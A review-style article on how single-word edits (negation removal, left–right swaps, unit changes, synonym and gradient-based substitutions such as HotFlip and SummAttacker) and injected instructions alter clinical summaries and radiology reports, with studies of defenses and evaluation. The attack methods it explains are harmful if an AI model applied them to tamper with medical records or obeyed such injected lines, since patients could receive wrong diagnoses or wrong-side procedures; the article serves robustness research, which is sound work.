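# Adversarial token edits that change medical conclusions in radiology report generation and clinical summarisation

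## Clinical text generators and the kinds of input edit

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Hospitals and researchers use LLMs to draft radiology reports from images and to summarise reports and patient records. An adversarial token edit is a change to one or a few words in a model's input, such as replacing "left" with "right", deleting "no" or misspelling a diagnosis. Researchers study how these edits affect the diagnosis, side of the body, severity or degree of certainty in the output. The word "adversarial" comes from computer security and is slightly misleading here. Some of the edits are attacks, but researchers make many of them only to measure a model's response, and some imitate mistakes that people and dictation software already make.

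*Trends and Trajectories in the Rise of Large Language Models in Radiology* (Al Zaabi, Alshibli and colleagues, 2025) found 67 empirical studies from 2022 to 2024, 44 of them from 2024 alone. Sixteen of the 67 dealt mainly with generating or summarising reports. Early results on unedited text were good. In *Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023), ten physicians compared summaries by GPT-4 with summaries by human experts and preferred the human version in only 19% of comparisons. In the radiology task, GPT-4 avoided some left–right confusions that the human experts had made. These results do not show what a model writes when the text it receives is wrong.

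### Four tasks and the text that goes into them

A radiology report usually has four parts: the reason for the referral, the technique, the findings (what the radiologist observed) and the impression (the conclusion, often a diagnosis or a ranked list of possible diagnoses). *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (Sloan, Clatworthy and colleagues, 2024) takes this structure from European guidelines. The impression matters most in practice. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* (Weng, Liu and Chen, 2023) cites a survey in which more than 40% of clinicians read only the conclusion, or read only the conclusion in detail.

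**Image to report.** The model receives one or more images and writes the findings, the impression or both. A vision-language model (one that takes images and text together) often also receives a good deal of text, which can be edited. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, gave chest X-ray models the reason for the scan, the technique and, where they existed, earlier studies with their reports. Models without this context wrote phrases like "new from prior exam" when they had been given no prior exam, and adding the context raised report quality in all three models tested. The text and images enter the model as one sequence. The referring clinician writes the reason for the scan and an earlier radiologist wrote the old report, so a mistake by either can affect how the model interprets an unaltered image.

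**Findings to impression.** The model works from text alone. Warr, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Specialised or Generic?*, trained models to write the conclusion from the findings section. In their chest CT collection, the conclusions were about a sixth as long as the findings. Radiologists commonly dictate the findings, so the speech-recognition software and whoever corrects its transcript both affect the input. If an image-to-report model drafted the findings, any errors it made are also in the input.

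**Impression to patient-friendly summary.** In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act has widened patients' access to their own reports, which most readers find difficult. Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, asked models to rewrite the impression in plain language. The input is short, averaging fewer than three numbered points for abdominal CT, and the model sees neither the findings nor the image. An edit to the impression can therefore change what the patient reads. The edit could come from the radiologist, the software that drafted or transcribed the text, or the patient, if the patient pastes the report into a chatbot.

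**Hospital notes to hospital course.** The hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, gave models every note charted before discharge, in date order, with timestamps and note types. This input has the most authors of the four, and some of them are now AI scribes, programs that turn a consultation into a note. *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors from three deployed scribes, found side errors and negation errors in more than one product. Any errors in a scribe's note become part of the summarising model's input.

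Deliberate tampering is also possible. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a review of security research on healthcare AI, describes who might have a motive. A patient might want to hide a stigmatised condition or move up a surgical waiting list, and a clinician might want to justify unnecessary treatment. Insurers have perhaps the strongest financial motive but little direct access. Criminals can break in through the old software that many hospitals still run. The review's argument is based mostly on incentives. Its example of clinicians' motives is a healthcare fraud prosecution with 193 defendants, which is evidence of a willingness to cheat but little evidence of how often anyone edits a model's input.

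### Why one token can carry so much

A language model processes and generates text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer splits text into these tokens. In the common method that Warr and colleagues describe, developers build a tokenizer by starting with the single characters in a large body of text and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. This method keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones. A general-purpose tokenizer splits "consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) into "cons-olid-ation" and "bronchovasculature" into seven pieces, whereas a tokenizer built from radiology reports keeps both intact. Words like "no" and "left" are common everywhere, so they normally take one token each. A disease name may therefore take several tokens, while the word that indicates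 whether the patient has the disease takes one.

The model writes its output token by token. Warr and colleagues give the standard formula for the probability of a text T made of tokens T₁ to T_S:

p(T) = ∏ₛ p(Tₛ | T₍<ₛ₎ ; θ)

T₍<ₛ₎ stands for all the tokens before position s, and θ for the model's parameters. In summarisation, those tokens include the source document, so changing one source token can shift the probability of every token in the summary, though the formula alone does not determine the size of the shift.

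Clinical text makes such changes costly, because it is terse and a single short word often does the work of a sentence:

- **"No".** Weng, Liu and Chen annotated 6,000 radiology reports and found that 39% of the important diagnostic keywords stood in negative statements, or in speculative ones unrelated to any abnormal finding. They had selected the reports by searching for words such as "fracture" and "pneumothorax", so the share may differ in other reports. Radiologists at their hospital sometimes write the negation as a bare "(−)".
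- **"Left".** Nothing else in a sentence need disagree if the side is wrong. Weng, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies*, point to wrong-side operations as the possible result, including the removal of a patient's only working kidney.
- **"Mild".** Severity words influence how quickly anyone acts, and "severe" fits grammatically wherever "mild" does.
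- **"mm".** Writing "cm" instead multiplies a length by ten. A 5 mm lung nodule often needs little or no follow-up, while a 5 cm mass calls for an urgent search for cancer. The error taxonomy in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* lists this confusion of units among the mistakes that reviewers should look for.

### Three kinds of edit

A **meaning-preserving edit** leaves the clinical content unchanged. Typos, synonyms and changes of word order count if a clinician would read the text the same way. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019), which covers text-to-text models in general, proposes that a successful attack of this kind should preserve meaning in the input and destroy it in the output. A robust model's output keeps its content after such an edit.

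A **meaning-changing edit** changes the text's clinical content. Paschali and colleagues built a radiologist-reviewed dictionary of 247 terms, each paired with alternatives that would alter a report's meaning. A model that follows its source should change its output after such an edit. If the summary stays the same, the model either missed the new word or overrode it.

An **injected instruction** is text that the model treats as a command when it should treat it as data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes this weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. A model can therefore treat a sentence in a retrieved document or an old report as if the user had written it. Studies of injected instructions in medical images and retrieved reports form a separate literature.

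An attacker with white-box access knows the system's internals, including its architecture and training data, and can compute which token to change. An attacker with black-box access can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs. NIST regards black-box attacks as more practical and white-box attacks mainly as a test of the worst case. Chang and colleagues expect clinicians in hospitals to have black-box access and the company that supplies the model to have far more.

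Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the result the study counts as a success. A typo study counts a changed diagnosis as a model failure, whereas a term-swap study like that of Paschali and colleagues counts an unchanged summary as one. The same rate therefore describes nearly opposite behaviour in the two designs.

### Two standards of correctness

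An output is faithful to its input text if it states what the text states, whether or not the text is correct. It is true of the patient if it matches the patient's actual condition. This distinction goes back to work on news summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted any span of a summary that the article did not support as a hallucination, then checked separately whether the unsupported material was correct. One model correctly added the year 2016 to a sentence about the London mayoral election, but the addition was unfaithful because the article never gave the year.

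More than 90% of the hallucinations that added outside material were wrong, so faithfulness to the source was a decent stand-in for truth. But that depends on the source being correct, and an edit that changes its meaning can make it wrong. Background knowledge can't replace a correct source either. A model can know when London held an election, but it can't work out from general medical knowledge which side of a patient's chest contains fluid. That requires the image, an examination or another part of the record.

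Clinical work has mostly adopted the first standard. *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization* (2021), which covers writing discharge summaries from earlier notes, defines a faithful summary as one that contains nothing from outside the source. It acknowledges that any sentence copied from the source automatically counts as faithful, which means copied errors do too.

### A constructed example

In an invented example, the impression in a radiology report is "No pneumothorax. Small left pleural effusion." A pneumothorax is air in the space between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse, and a pleural effusion is fluid in the same space. Suppose the impression is correct and a model must rewrite it for the patient without any other information.

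| Edit | Text the model receives | What a good system writes | Faithful to the source | True of the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No pneumothorax. Small left pleural effusion. | No air around the lungs; a little fluid around the left lung. | Yes | Yes |
| Meaning-preserving | No pneumothorx. Small left-sided pleural effusion. | The same as for the unedited text. | Yes | Yes |
| Meaning-changing (side) | No pneumothorax. Small right pleural effusion. | No air around the lungs; a little fluid around the right lung. | Yes | No |
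| Meaning-changing (negation) | Pneumothorax. Small left pleural effusion. | Air around a lung, which can make it collapse; a little fluid around the left lung. | Yes | No |
| Injected instruction | The original text plus a line telling the software to leave out the fluid. | The same as for the unedited text. | Yes | Yes |

The typo and the injected line are the easy cases, at least in principle. Neither changes the clinical content, so one output can satisfy both standards. A system that omits the effusion because of the injected line fails both.

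The side swap is harder, because "small right pleural effusion" is an ordinary phrase and nothing in the text reveals the edit. Writing "right" is the best policy for a summariser that has only this text, since "left" would be a guess, and wrong for every patient whose fluid really is on the right. But the summary is still wrong for this patient, and a clinician who relies on it to drain the fluid may put the needle into the wrong side of the chest. A system that also had the image or an earlier report could point out the conflict and ask the radiologist to resolve it. The missing "no" leaves a fainter clue. A radiologist who had seen a pneumothorax would normally give its side and size, so a careful system might query the bare word.

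*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) treats a statement as supported by a document when the document implies it. A faithful output therefore contains only statements that the edited impression implies, while a true output contains only statements that a correct description of the patient implies. After a meaning-preserving edit, the impression and the correct description agree on everything the impression covers. After the side swap, the impression places the fluid on the right and the correct description places it on the left, so no statement of which side the fluid is on can be both faithful and true. An output can avoid this conflict only by leaving out the side ("a little fluid around one lung"), which withholds information the reader needs.

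Automatic scoring can have the same blind spot. Radiologists' time is scarce, so many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, often against the source text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints instructions telling one such judge to assess whether a clinician would come away from a note with a materially different understanding than the consultation transcript supports, but not whether the note matches the patient's actual condition. Paschali and colleagues used GPT-5 as their judge. It agreed with two radiologists (0.55 and 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1) about as much as they agreed with each other (0.53), which is moderate agreement at best.

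In one of their cases, the original impression reported mild thickening of the gallbladder wall with no evidence of cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. The researchers changed "mild" to "severe" and "no evidence" to "cannot exclude". The model's summary for the patient described severe thickening and added that inflammation "cannot be ruled out". The judge gave it the top score for faithfulness, for preserving the degree of certainty and for reflecting both edits, and recorded no hallucination. Those scores are right for this test, which checks whether small qualifying words survive the rewriting. But if the original impression was correct, the summary gives the patient a frightening and false account of a minor finding, and may lead to a needless trip to the emergency department. A summariser with a perfect score on this test would also pass on any such error in a radiologist's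 dictation.

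## How one changed word can change the generated conclusion

### From an edited input to a different sentence

Each output token depends on the whole input and on the output so far. An edit to the input can therefore affect every output token directly, and if it changes one of them, that token also affects all the later ones.

The second effect can turn a small shift in probability into a different diagnosis. In an invented example, a model writing an impression from the findings gives "No" a probability of 0.52 as the first token and "Small" 0.44. If the model always picks the most probable token, it writes "No pneumothorax". If a rewording elsewhere in the findings shifts the probabilities to 0.46 and 0.50, it writes "Small pneumothorax" instead and probably goes on to recommend a follow-up X-ray. Had "No" started at 0.97, the model would still have written "No" after the same shift. The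 effect of an edit therefore depends on how close the probabilities were beforehand, which a reader can't see from the finished impression. This may be part of why models tend to correct blatant errors in their input but accept ambiguous ones.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, measured how much can depend on a single output token. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question, then substituted likely alternatives at each token of the answer and let the model finish many times from there. In one case, most continuations correctly named the actress Robin Tunney until the 34th token, after which they switched to a different actress. Some of these "forking tokens" were words with obvious content, such as a year, but others were punctuation marks or spaces. The experiment changed output tokens, not the input, so it is evidence only for the second effect.

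*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) examines a small Llama model's solutions to three arithmetic problems. Each time, the model's first choice at the point where possible solutions diverged was a very common word or punctuation mark, and the solution that followed left out a quantity from the problem, such as a duration of 24 weeks. When the researchers reduced the model's general preference for frequent words, a rarer word that had ranked second or third came first, and the solution kept the quantity. Radiology models might have a similar preference for openings like "No acute", since normal findings are common in reports, but three arithmetic problems aren't enough to establish that.

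Edits that keep the meaning can also have effects that grow inside the network. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) reports that such edits changed the answers of three open models (from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families) in 28.8% to 45.1% of cases. An index of this amplification predicted only modestly which answers would change (0.679 at best, where 0.5 is chance). Restoring the original internal values at selected points in the network recovered 71.7% of the failures in Llama, 5.0% in Mistral and none in Qwen, so there seems to be no common location that a developer could repair.

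### Estimating which word to change

An attacker who wanted the most damaging single substitution could simply try them all. For a text of 30 words and a vocabulary of 40,000, that means 1.2 million runs of the model. *HotFlip* (2017) introduced a shortcut, originally for swapping single characters in the input of text classifiers. Each token w enters a model as a vector, e_w. The loss L is a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct output, and its gradient ∇L describes how L responds to tiny movements of the vector in each direction. The estimated effect of replacing w with w′ is

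L(w′) − L(w) ≈ (e_w′ − e_w) · ∇L

This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, so it treats the loss as linear. It is fast because one backward pass gives the gradient at every position, and one matrix multiplication then scores every candidate word.

As a made-up example, suppose that the word "small" has the vector (1.0, 0.5) and that the gradient at its position is (0.4, −0.2). The slope flattens with distance, so the true change equals the estimate minus 0.15 times the squared length of the jump.

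| Replacement | Its vector | e_w′ − e_w | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minor | (1.2, 0.4) | (0.2, −0.1) | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| little | (0.8, 0.9) | (−0.2, 0.4) | −0.16 | −0.19 |
| violin | (3.0, −1.5) | (2.0, −2.0) | +1.20 | 0.00 |

"Violin" has by far the highest estimate. If the model had given the correct output a probability of 0.60, the estimate implies that "violin" would lower it to 0.18, but the true probability stays at 0.60. "Minor" lowers the true probability to 0.55. The estimate is good for short jumps and poor for long ones, and it does not account for meaning.

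An attacker can change a pixel in an image by a tiny amount, and the slope accurately estimates the effect of such a small change. Text doesn't allow tiny changes, because the points between word vectors don't correspond to words. In *Seq2Sick*, an early attack on summarisers, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) tried searching the whole space for the best vector and then taking the nearest real word, but all 100 attempts to force a chosen keyword into a summary failed. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), on attacks that plant text in document collections, reports that the word with the highest estimated effect was the best swap 9% of the time, and that the best swap was among the top ten 58% of the time. In practice, attackers use the estimates to make a shortlist and then run the model on each candidate.

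The formula has other limits. In models that split words into pieces, a substitution can change the splitting, so the old and new vectors no longer line up. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019), a survey, notes that HotFlip produced only a few successful examples with one or two changes under strict constraints on meaning. The attacker also needs white-box access, or at least a similar model to compute the gradient on. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) still uses the formula, but as a defense, choosing replacement tokens that make a model's output less useful for training a copy.

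### Attacks on news summarisers

Most of the early work on summaries used news. Cheng and colleagues attacked a recurrent network (an older design that reads text one word at a time) that wrote headlines from single sentences. In one attack, they tried to make the new headline differ from the original at every position, which succeeded for 84% to 86% of sentences with two or three changed words on average. In another, they tried to make the headline contain chosen keywords. This worked more than 99% of the time for one keyword, with about two changes, but only about 40% of the time for three keywords, with about nine changes.

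However, the inputs were often nonsense. In one, the attack replaced the verb "ordered" with "jean-sebastien" in a sentence about Slobodan Milosevic sending his army back to barracks, and the headline became a statement about NATO. The researchers used a sentiment classifier to check that meaning survived, and its result changed for only 2.2% of the attacked sentences. This is a very weak check, because replacing a verb can destroy a sentence's meaning without changing its sentiment.

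Chen, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation*, made the edits more natural. Their method, SummAttacker, picks the input word that the summariser weights most heavily during generation, excluding names of people and places. A language model proposes ten replacements that fit the sentence, and SummAttacker chooses the one whose vector is closest to the direction that harms the summary. Changing one word per text lowered the scores of every existing model they tested on short news items. In one example, changing "government" to "party" turned a summary about Barack Obama's economic policies into one urging voters to back "gop" policies, which attributes Obama's policies to the Republicans. In the data, "party" occurred with "gop" six times as often as "government" did, so the new word seems to have led the model to write "gop".

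Short texts were more vulnerable than long ones, probably because each word matters more when there are fewer of them. If that holds for clinical text, a three-line impression is a riskier input than a full set of hospital notes. Some of the supposed synonyms are doubtful, though. "Party" doesn't mean "government", and another example replaced "wildfire" with "bonfire". Part of the change in the summaries was therefore reasonable, because the edits had changed the meaning of the text.

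Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, exploited the tendency of summarisers to rely on a document's opening sentences. They edited the lead sentence of the first of several news articles and measured how often its content still appeared in the summary. Replacing words with synonyms lowered this share from 87.4% to 36.2% for the summarisation model BART, but only from 92.7% to 87.3% for GPT-3.5. Replacing words with versions spelled in look-alike characters lowered GPT-3.5's share to 36.6%, and moving the sentence to the end of its article, with no word changed, lowered it to 28.7%. These figures measure omission and don't show whether the rest of the summary was accurate, although an omitted first line in a radiology impression could well be the diagnosis.

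Newer models have replaced all of these systems, including the chatbots, so the success rates are weak evidence of how a current model would behave. Researchers have since also computed attacks against radiology report generators.

### When does an edit keep the meaning?

The criterion from *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, that an attack should preserve the input's meaning and destroy the output's, comes with a score:

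S = s_src + d_tgt

The score S adds the similarity between the original and edited inputs, from 0 to 1, to the relative fall in the output's similarity to a reference translation. An attack succeeds when S exceeds 1, meaning that it damaged the output more than the input. In French-to-English translation by a recurrent network, with three substitutions per sentence, swapping letters inside words scored 0.87 + 0.24, or 1.10. Replacing words with near neighbours in the vector space scored 0.78 + 0.15, or 0.93, which fails. Unrestricted gradient-based replacement scored almost exactly 1.

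The principle suits clinical typos well, but the similarity measure does not. It compares short runs of characters, and "small left pleural effusion" shares most of them with "small right pleural effusion", so it would count swapping left for right as largely meaning-preserving. A human rater would do better, because the researchers' six-level scale for human raters has a level for texts in which some key information differs, and this swap belongs there.

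Automatic methods for choosing synonyms are unreliable. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 substitutions made by a well-known attack that uses a synonym dictionary. Only 20.2% were synonyms in the sense the sentence required, and 75.4% were synonyms of some other sense, as when "urge" replaces "recommend" in a film review. Methods that take candidates from a language model were worse. Of every 30 words that one of them proposed, an average of 0.08 were true synonyms, and some were antonyms. Filtering by the similarity of word vectors did not reliably remove the bad candidates. Words used in the same contexts tend to have similar vectors, and "left" and "right" have nearly identical contexts.

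Clinical vocabulary makes it harder to tell whether an edit preserves meaning. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, give an example in which the attack changes "acute STEMI" to "severe STEMI" and treat the meaning as preserved. A STEMI is a type of heart attack. "Acute" means that it is recent, and "severe" describes how bad it is. The model had to judge whether the statement followed from an electrocardiogram and a heart scan. It answered that the original statement did and that the edited one was undetermined, which the study counts as an error. But evidence of a recent heart attack needn't be evidence of a severe one, so the second answer is defensible. Spelling edits can also change the meaning, as when a two-letter slip turns "hypotension" into "hypertension". Requiring edits to preserve meaning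 is therefore usable for clinical text only if someone with clinical knowledge decides which edits do.

### LAPD: diagnosis flips in a reduced space

Vijayaraj (2025), in *Embeddings to Diagnosis*, studied clinical notes with a method called Latent Agentic Perturbation Diagnostics (LAPD). Language models wrote synthetic notes from a dataset of simulated consultations, 100 for each of seven diagnoses, including pneumonia, asthma and acid reflux. Vijayaraj then edited the notes in four ways:

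- **Masking** replaced clinical terms with a blank marker.
- **Negation** reversed them, so that "has chest pain" became "no chest pain".
- **Synonym replacement** substituted equivalent terms.
- **Numerical edits** changed vital signs and laboratory values by 5% to 15%.

Each edit affected 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the clinical terms in a note. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and the medical model MedGemma, gave diagnoses based on the resulting notes.

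The study's main measure is the Latent Diagnosis Flip Rate (LDFR). A separate, frozen model, ClinicalBERT, turns each note into 768 numbers. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the notes differ most, reduces these to 30 or 40. A simple classifier, trained on the unedited notes, then predicts the diagnosis from the reduced numbers. If d₀ is its prediction for the original note and d_t its prediction after an edit of strength t, then

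LDFR(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ 𝕀[d₀⁽ⁱ⁾ ≠ d_t⁽ⁱ⁾]

where N is the number of notes and 𝕀 equals 1 when the two predictions differ and 0 when they match. In words, LDFR is the share of notes that cross a boundary between diagnoses.

By this definition, the rate must be zero before any edits, but the published LDFR column starts at 91% and falls as the edits increase. The column evidently shows how often the classifier agreed with the language model's diagnosis, which matches the paper's discussion. The results below use that reading. The real notes are 90 discharge summaries from a US hospital database.

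| Edit | Synthetic notes: agreement at 0%, 25% and 100% of terms | Real notes: agreement at 0%, 25% and 100% of terms |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 91%, 55%, 35% | 69%, 52%, 42% |
| Negation | 91%, 85%, 71% | 69%, 40%, 42% |
| Synonyms | 91%, 88%, 73% | 70%, 69%, 60% |
| Numbers | 91%, 89%, 89% | 69%, 69%, 68% |

Masking and negation did the most damage, while changing the numbers by up to 15% did almost none. Masking also reduced the accuracy of the models' own diagnoses the most. These models probably depended heavily on explicitly named symptoms.

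This is much weaker evidence of changes in generated text. The 768 numbers come from ClinicalBERT, not the models under test, so a crossing describes how ClinicalBERT represents the note. Agreement between the classifier and the language model can fall when either one changes its diagnosis and the other does not. On real notes, they already disagreed about 30% of the time before any edit. Some diagnoses should also change when symptoms are masked or negated. Two clinicians rated five unedited notes, but no clinician judged whether the edited notes still supported the original diagnosis, as Vijayaraj acknowledges. The smallest edit affected a quarter of a note's clinical terms, far more than one word.

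In one of the paper's examples, every clinical term in a note about acid reflux was masked. The model's final reasoning still supported acid reflux, partly because one of the prompts supplied the diagnosis. But the model had filled the blanks with hypertension, diabetes and a diuretic, none of which appeared in the original, and had changed the patient from overweight to underweight. A summary built on that reasoning would be wrong about the patient, but a flip rate would not record the errors because the diagnosis stayed the same.

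Counting flips in a model's own answers avoids the separate encoder, but the flip rate doesn't show how much accuracy falls. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano changed about 19.5% of their answers under the same kind of edit, but accuracy fell by 6 points for one and 8 for the other, since some flips replace one wrong answer with another. A low flip rate can also be misleading. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) describes a compressed model that seldom flipped because it could no longer extract the relevant facts.

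### Training on edited text

The usual reply to these attacks is adversarial training, in which developers add attacked examples to the training data along with the correct answers. The 2019 translation study writes the new loss as

L′(x, y) = (1 − α) · NLL(x, y) + α · NLL(x̂, y)

where x is the original input, x̂ the attacked one, y the correct output and α the weight on the attacked example. NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is the ordinary training loss. Both terms have the same y, so the method teaches the model to give the same output for both inputs. That is right only if the edit kept the meaning. In the translation experiments, training on swapped letters cut the damage from such attacks on French sentences from 23.6% to 15.7% and left normal performance almost unchanged. Training on unrestricted substitutions lowered normal performance when the model saw only attacked text, and it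 gave no protection against swapped letters.

Moradi and Samwald tested the method on four biomedical language models and five tasks, such as classifying sentences from abstracts and answering research questions. Character-level attacks lowered performance by an average of 21 points, and word-level attacks by 18.9. Adversarial training regained an average of 11.3 points, a little over half of the loss, and raised performance on unedited text by 2.4 points. However, the models were tested against the same kinds of attack that they had trained on, and none of the tasks involved writing a report or a summary. The "acute" and "severe" example also suggests a drawback, because a model that trains on such pairs with the same label learns to treat the two words as interchangeable.

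Chen and colleagues trained a version of the summarisation model BART on SummAttacker's output, random spelling errors and artificially varied internal states. On attacked news items, its summaries scored 38.2 for word overlap, against 35.2 for ordinary BART and 36.6 for the best competing method. Their version still scored lower on attacked text than on clean text.

*RanAT4BIE* (2025), on extracting information from biomedical text, observes that language researchers now use adversarial training mostly to raise general accuracy. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, found that varying how the training text was split into tokens improved resistance to random and adversarial changes without slowing the model in use. A typo often changes how a word splits, so the approach might help with misspelled clinical terms, though the researchers did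 not set out to test that.

Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, trained a model to recognise, for example, whether an article describes a randomised trial. They replaced the names of diseases, drugs and body parts with generic markers in half of the training texts, and added a second objective that penalised the model for encoding an article's topic. Together these changes made the model more robust without the usual loss of accuracy on normal text. The method works because an article's study design doesn't depend on which disease or body part it covers. A radiology summariser, however, must report the disease and body part, so training it to ignore changes in those words would make it more robust to attack but also more likely to write "left" when the radiologist wrote "right".

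## Experiments that swap clinical terms in radiology impressions

Paschali and colleagues deliberately changed the meaning of real radiology impressions by replacing clinical terms, whereas some of the damage in the attacks on news summarisers came from edits that changed the meaning by accident. They had six language models rewrite the edited impressions for patients and measured how often the rewrites reflected the new terms, counting a summary that ignored the edit as a failure. This is the most direct controlled test so far of how a changed word affects a medical summary.

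### The dictionary and the edits

The impressions came from three public collections: 5,125 abdominal CT reports, 3,676 reports on chest CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, and 5,000 MRI reports on the brain, spine, breast, knee and other regions. The median CT impression had fewer than 60 words, while the median MRI impression had 143 because the researchers had picked the MRI reports with the longest impressions. They edited all 13,801 impressions, then drew 100 at random from each collection for the models to summarise.

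The substitutions came from a dictionary of 247 terms with 985 alternatives. Software extracted medical terms from the impressions, represented each one as a vector, and proposed alternatives whose vectors were fairly similar but not the most similar. This method tends to find antonyms, which suit the purpose. Filters then removed synonyms, plurals and words of a different grammatical type, and favoured direct opposites for words of severity and certainty. A fourth-year radiology resident reviewed the final list. The researchers deliberately did not use language models for the editing. Other teams had used models to write the errors (ReXErr) or trained one to grade the output (MedVAL), but a model can make mistakes in either role.

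The dictionary covers descriptors such as "mild" (63 terms), diseases (57), anatomy (47), location (38), findings (25), expressions of certainty (9) and types of scan (8). Measurements are an eighth category without dictionary entries, and a program changed each eligible measurement with a probability of one half, for example from 1.5 cm to 3.3 mm. Some swaps resemble ordinary slips, such as "substantial" becoming "small". Others are meant as worst cases, such as "adenoma" (a benign tumour) becoming "adenocarcinoma" (a cancer), although dictation software can make such errors too.

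There were three levels of substitution:

- Level 1 replaced one term.
- Level 2 replaced two terms from each of two categories, four in total.
- Level 3 replaced four terms from each of four categories, sixteen in total.

If an impression had too few suitable terms, the program replaced as many as it could. Sixteen replacements in a 58-word impression would alter more than a quarter of it, so level 3 tests heavy corruption and provides only weak evidence about token edits. The program also prioritised the terms it had used least. This spread the edits across the dictionary, but the results don't reflect how often each kind of error occurs in practice.

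A second type of edit removed text. The program deleted the numbered point with the most medical keywords at the lower level and up to three such points at the higher level. If the impression was a single sentence, the program deleted one keyword at random.

### How GPT-5 scored the summaries

The six summarising models were GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, MedGemma (Google's medical model, with 27 billion parameters), Llama 3.3 (70 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen 3 (4 billion). Each received two prompts: a single sentence asking for a patient-friendly summary, and a longer prompt that told the model, among other things, to avoid unnecessarily alarming language and to be reassuring where appropriate. The 300 impressions, six models, two prompts and five edit conditions (three levels of substitution and two of removal) gave 18,000 pairs, each made up of a summary of the original impression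 and a summary of the edited one.

GPT-5 judged every pair in two steps. It first reduced each text to a list of findings, each with a condition, location, severity and certainty. Certainty could take only five values: "no evidence", "possible", "likely", "confirmed" and "uncertain". In the gallbladder example, where "mild" became "severe" and "no evidence" became "cannot exclude", the list for the original impression would contain a mildly thickened wall and no evidence of inflammation. The list for the edited impression would contain a severely thickened wall and possible or uncertain inflammation. GPT-5 then compared the lists for both impressions and both summaries, and gave the summary of the edited impression four scores:

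- Factual faithfulness (0 or 1) measures whether the facts that the edit left alone kept their condition, location, severity and certainty.
- Sensitivity to changes (0, 1 or 2) measures whether the summary missed the edits, reflected them partly or reflected them clearly.
- Certainty fidelity (0 or 1) measures whether the summary kept the degree of diagnostic certainty. The judge's instructions define 0 as increased certainty and don't explain how to score a summary that sounds less certain than the impression.
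- Hallucination (yes or no) records whether the summary contains anything absent from all three of the other texts.

Two cases in the supplement show how faithfulness and sensitivity scores can differ. In one, the researchers changed "mild" enlargement of the lymph nodes near the right lung to "marked". Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote only that the patient had "enlarged lymph nodes near your right lung". The judge scored this as faithful because the summary kept the condition and its location, but gave it 0 for sensitivity. In the other, the researchers changed blood clots in both lungs to clots in one lung. Llama 3.3 followed the edit exactly and scored 2 for sensitivity, but scored 0 for faithfulness because it placed the clots in "the smaller airways" instead of blood vessels. The judge recorded no hallucination in this summary, although neither the original nor the edited impression included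 clots in the airways.

### What reached the patient's summary

The table gives the judge's results for the three models that did best in the published figures. In cells with two numbers, the first is for the longer prompt and the second for the single sentence.

| Model | Faithful, after substitution | Faithful, after removal | Hallucination, after substitution | Hallucination, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
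| GPT-5-mini | 85%, 86% | 94%, 95% | 28%, 30% | 14%, 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76%, 70% | 91%, 88% | 35%, 36% | 23–28% |
| MedGemma | 67%, 71% | 83%, 87% | 42%, 41% | 23–28% |

The two smallest models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, were faithful less than half the time after substitution and hallucinated in 61% to 71% of summaries. The prompt made no significant difference on average, but Qwen 3 did worse on all four scores with the longer prompt. The type of report mattered more, with the odds of a faithful summary 4.6 times as high for the chest CT impressions as for the MRI impressions. The MRI impressions were more than twice as long, and longer texts give a model more chances to fail because a single altered fact makes a summary unfaithful.

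For sensitivity, GPT-5-mini reflected the substitutions fully in 39% to 40% of summaries, partly in 42% to 43%, and not at all in about 18%. After removal, it reflected the edit fully in 87% to 90% of summaries, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about the same. A high score after removal is almost automatic, because a summarising model can't restore a deleted finding unless the rest of the text implies it. Paschali and colleagues suggest instead that removal is easier to handle because it leaves a salient gap in the source, but the model sees only the edited impression and has no original to compare it with. The cases that fell short probably include some errors by the judge and some impressions that mention the same finding twice.

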